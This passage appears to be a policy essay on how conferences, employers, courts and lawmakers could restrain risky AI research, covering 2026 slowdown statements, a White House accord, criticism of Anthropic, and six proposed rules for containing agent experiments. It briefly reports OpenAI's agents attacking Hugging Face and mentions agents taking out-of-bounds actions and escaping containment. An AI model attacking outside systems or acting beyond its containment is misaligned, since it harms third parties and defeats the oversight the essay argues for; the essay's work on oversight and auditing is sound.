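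Conferences already have many of the means to penalize misconduct. ICLR rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) allows the conference to suspend offenders from future meetings or report them to their employers and funders, and offenders can appeal. NeurIPS can also let ICML and ICLR examine its submission records on a secure server to catch collusion and other dishonesty. The same arrangement could help conferences share confirmed ethical concerns.

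### The calls to slow down in 2026

Attempts to slow frontier development are much more ambitious. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, rather than asking their employers to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A public statement is good at this because each worried employee learns that many others are worried and that their employers know it.

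The companies' leaders followed in September. In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

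Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

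On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start".

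By the end of September, the industry was alarmed and had produced several statements and a short accord. Embedded evaluators may be able to detect breaches, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. But nobody had written down what pace would be too fast, and a company that broke the accord would face no formal penalty.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) tried to fill these gaps with proposals for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposals cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

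Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the plan is too weak. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

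### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its promises. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #86* that the effort was led by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that publishes their newsletter. But in its own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says that it "joined" a coalition.

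More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including many who rarely agree. Among them were Nate Soares, who leads an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants to accelerate AI. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face also signed, as did Tom Dietterich, who had earlier called for better engineering of agents.

The critics have some solid evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cite this decision. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a different complaint. She says in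 the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on possible catastrophes at the expense of harms that current chatbots can cause.

Anthropic's defence is that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to be more careful too, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also says that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, though outsiders cannot tell when the company ought to reach that conclusion.

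Both accounts can be right about different practices. OpenAI copied the promise of embedded evaluators within days, because accepting evaluators hurts a company much less than losing a lead. A promise to stop training while competitors continue could put a company out of business, and competition weakened that promise. A race to the top therefore seems likely to spread precautions that do little harm to a company's competitive position, but unlikely to produce a slowdown without help.

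The statement expresses public disapproval but contains no rule that could become a norm of restraint. Its signatories don't say what Anthropic would have to do to satisfy them, and they probably couldn't agree. Soares and Verdon, for example, can both object to the company's image while wanting the company to do opposite things. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. The statement may still affect recruitment, or make another company hesitate before advertising its caution. That could backfire if companies conclude that promising safety attracts more criticism than saying nothing.

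### Seven levers

| Lever | Whom it reaches | How fast it acts | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Authors and reviewers, including company staff who want to publish | One reviewing cycle, usually months | They submit elsewhere, post a preprint or publish nothing |
| Journals | Researchers who need journal articles, especially in biology and medicine | Months to years | They choose another journal or a conference |
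| Funders | Grant holders, before the work begins | The next round of grants | They use company or private money |
| Universities | Staff and students, whoever pays for the work | Days to stop a study, often years to write a policy | They leave, or do the work at a company |
| Employers | Company researchers, including those who build frontier models | Immediately | Managers change the rule when it becomes expensive |
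| Liability | Anyone whose carelessness causes damage that a victim can prove | Usually years after the harm | They settle privately, or nobody traces the harm to them |
| Law | Everyone in the country, and sometimes foreign companies that sell there | Years to pass, then quickly | They move, use exemptions or rely on weak enforcement |

The first four levers reach most academics but very little of the work on frontier models. For academics, funders and universities can intervene at the best time, but conferences can change their rules faster and apply them across borders. These levers work best together. For example, a university can require a containment plan, and a conference can ask whether the researchers followed it.

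Inside the companies, employers can act fastest, but they control both the rule and the penalty. OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who describe the consequences in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that colleagues no longer know what they may discuss with outside safety organisations. Accounts of the dismissals differ, and the three deny one accusation about a leak. Whoever is right, staff who don't know what they may discuss will probably say less to outsiders, which makes accidents harder to discover. Employees also have some power, since companies compete for them. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included 394 people who worked at OpenAI.

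Liability may become more important soon. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the usual practice in a field is evidence of what is reasonable. A written norm among researchers could therefore affect companies that never signed it. Courts can also demand more than the usual practice. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm, because the boats lacked working radios on which the crews would have heard storm warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt available precautions.

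Only law can bind every frontier developer in a country at once. Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose and assess risks, whereas Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, has called for a national law that could block unsafe models. Lawmakers move slowly and may write into law whatever the largest companies already do, which is one reason critics are suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. Researchers who have tested a rule in their own laboratories can at least tell lawmakers whether it works.

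### A first set of rules

People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on how to run an experiment. These six rules would be a possible start:

| Rule | Who would probably refuse |
|---|---|
| Keep agents away from real systems unless someone outside the team has approved a written reason | Testers who think only the live internet gives realistic results |
| Tell anyone the experiment has harmed within three days of discovering it | Companies whose lawyers fear that an early notice will invite a lawsuit |
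| Report the containment, the number of runs and every out-of-bounds action | Companies that treat these details as trade secrets |
| Before release, write down who could misuse the work and who already bears its costs | Researchers who consider ethics statements bureaucratic |
| Give every withheld result a date for reconsidering the decision | People who want some results to stay secret for good, and people who reject any withholding |
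| Don't punish staff who raise safety concerns with agreed outside bodies | Employers who think this would protect leaks |

Supporters of openness could accept these rules because the rules require more reporting and don't ban open weights. People who see AI as a normal technology could accept them because the rules govern experiments without restricting who may use the results. The fourth rule includes present harms, though some ethics researchers would reasonably say that the people affected should also have a vote. Advocates of engineering care would find most of the list familiar.

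People who want to slow AI development would have the most serious objection, which is that a company could follow every rule on the list and still build superintelligence next year. They might sign the list as a minimum, as long as nobody presented it as a substitute for a slowdown. Adding a pause to the list would lose the support of most advocates of openness and many people who see AI as a normal technology, so a pause needs its own campaign and probably its own law.

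A conference could begin with the rules on containment and reporting, since an outsider with the logs can check them. Researchers submitting papers about agents would sign both rules, and the chairs would pick 50 of these papers at random and ask for the logs. If 5% of the papers broke the rules and audits always revealed violations, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But with 1,000 such papers, each offender would face only a 5% chance of an audit. The penalty would have to be harsher than one rejected paper to deter anyone, and a suspension for lying about the logs might be enough. NeurIPS already counts intentional misrepresentation of research results as falsification, so its policy would need only a small change to cover false statements about containment.

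Auditors would need time and some knowledge of security, and teams would have to remove personal data and working attacks from the logs first. A trial with ten papers would show how much work this takes. The group with the security agent could volunteer for the trial. Meanwhile, it could describe in its next paper how it contained the agent, and its members could ask for the same information when they review other papers.
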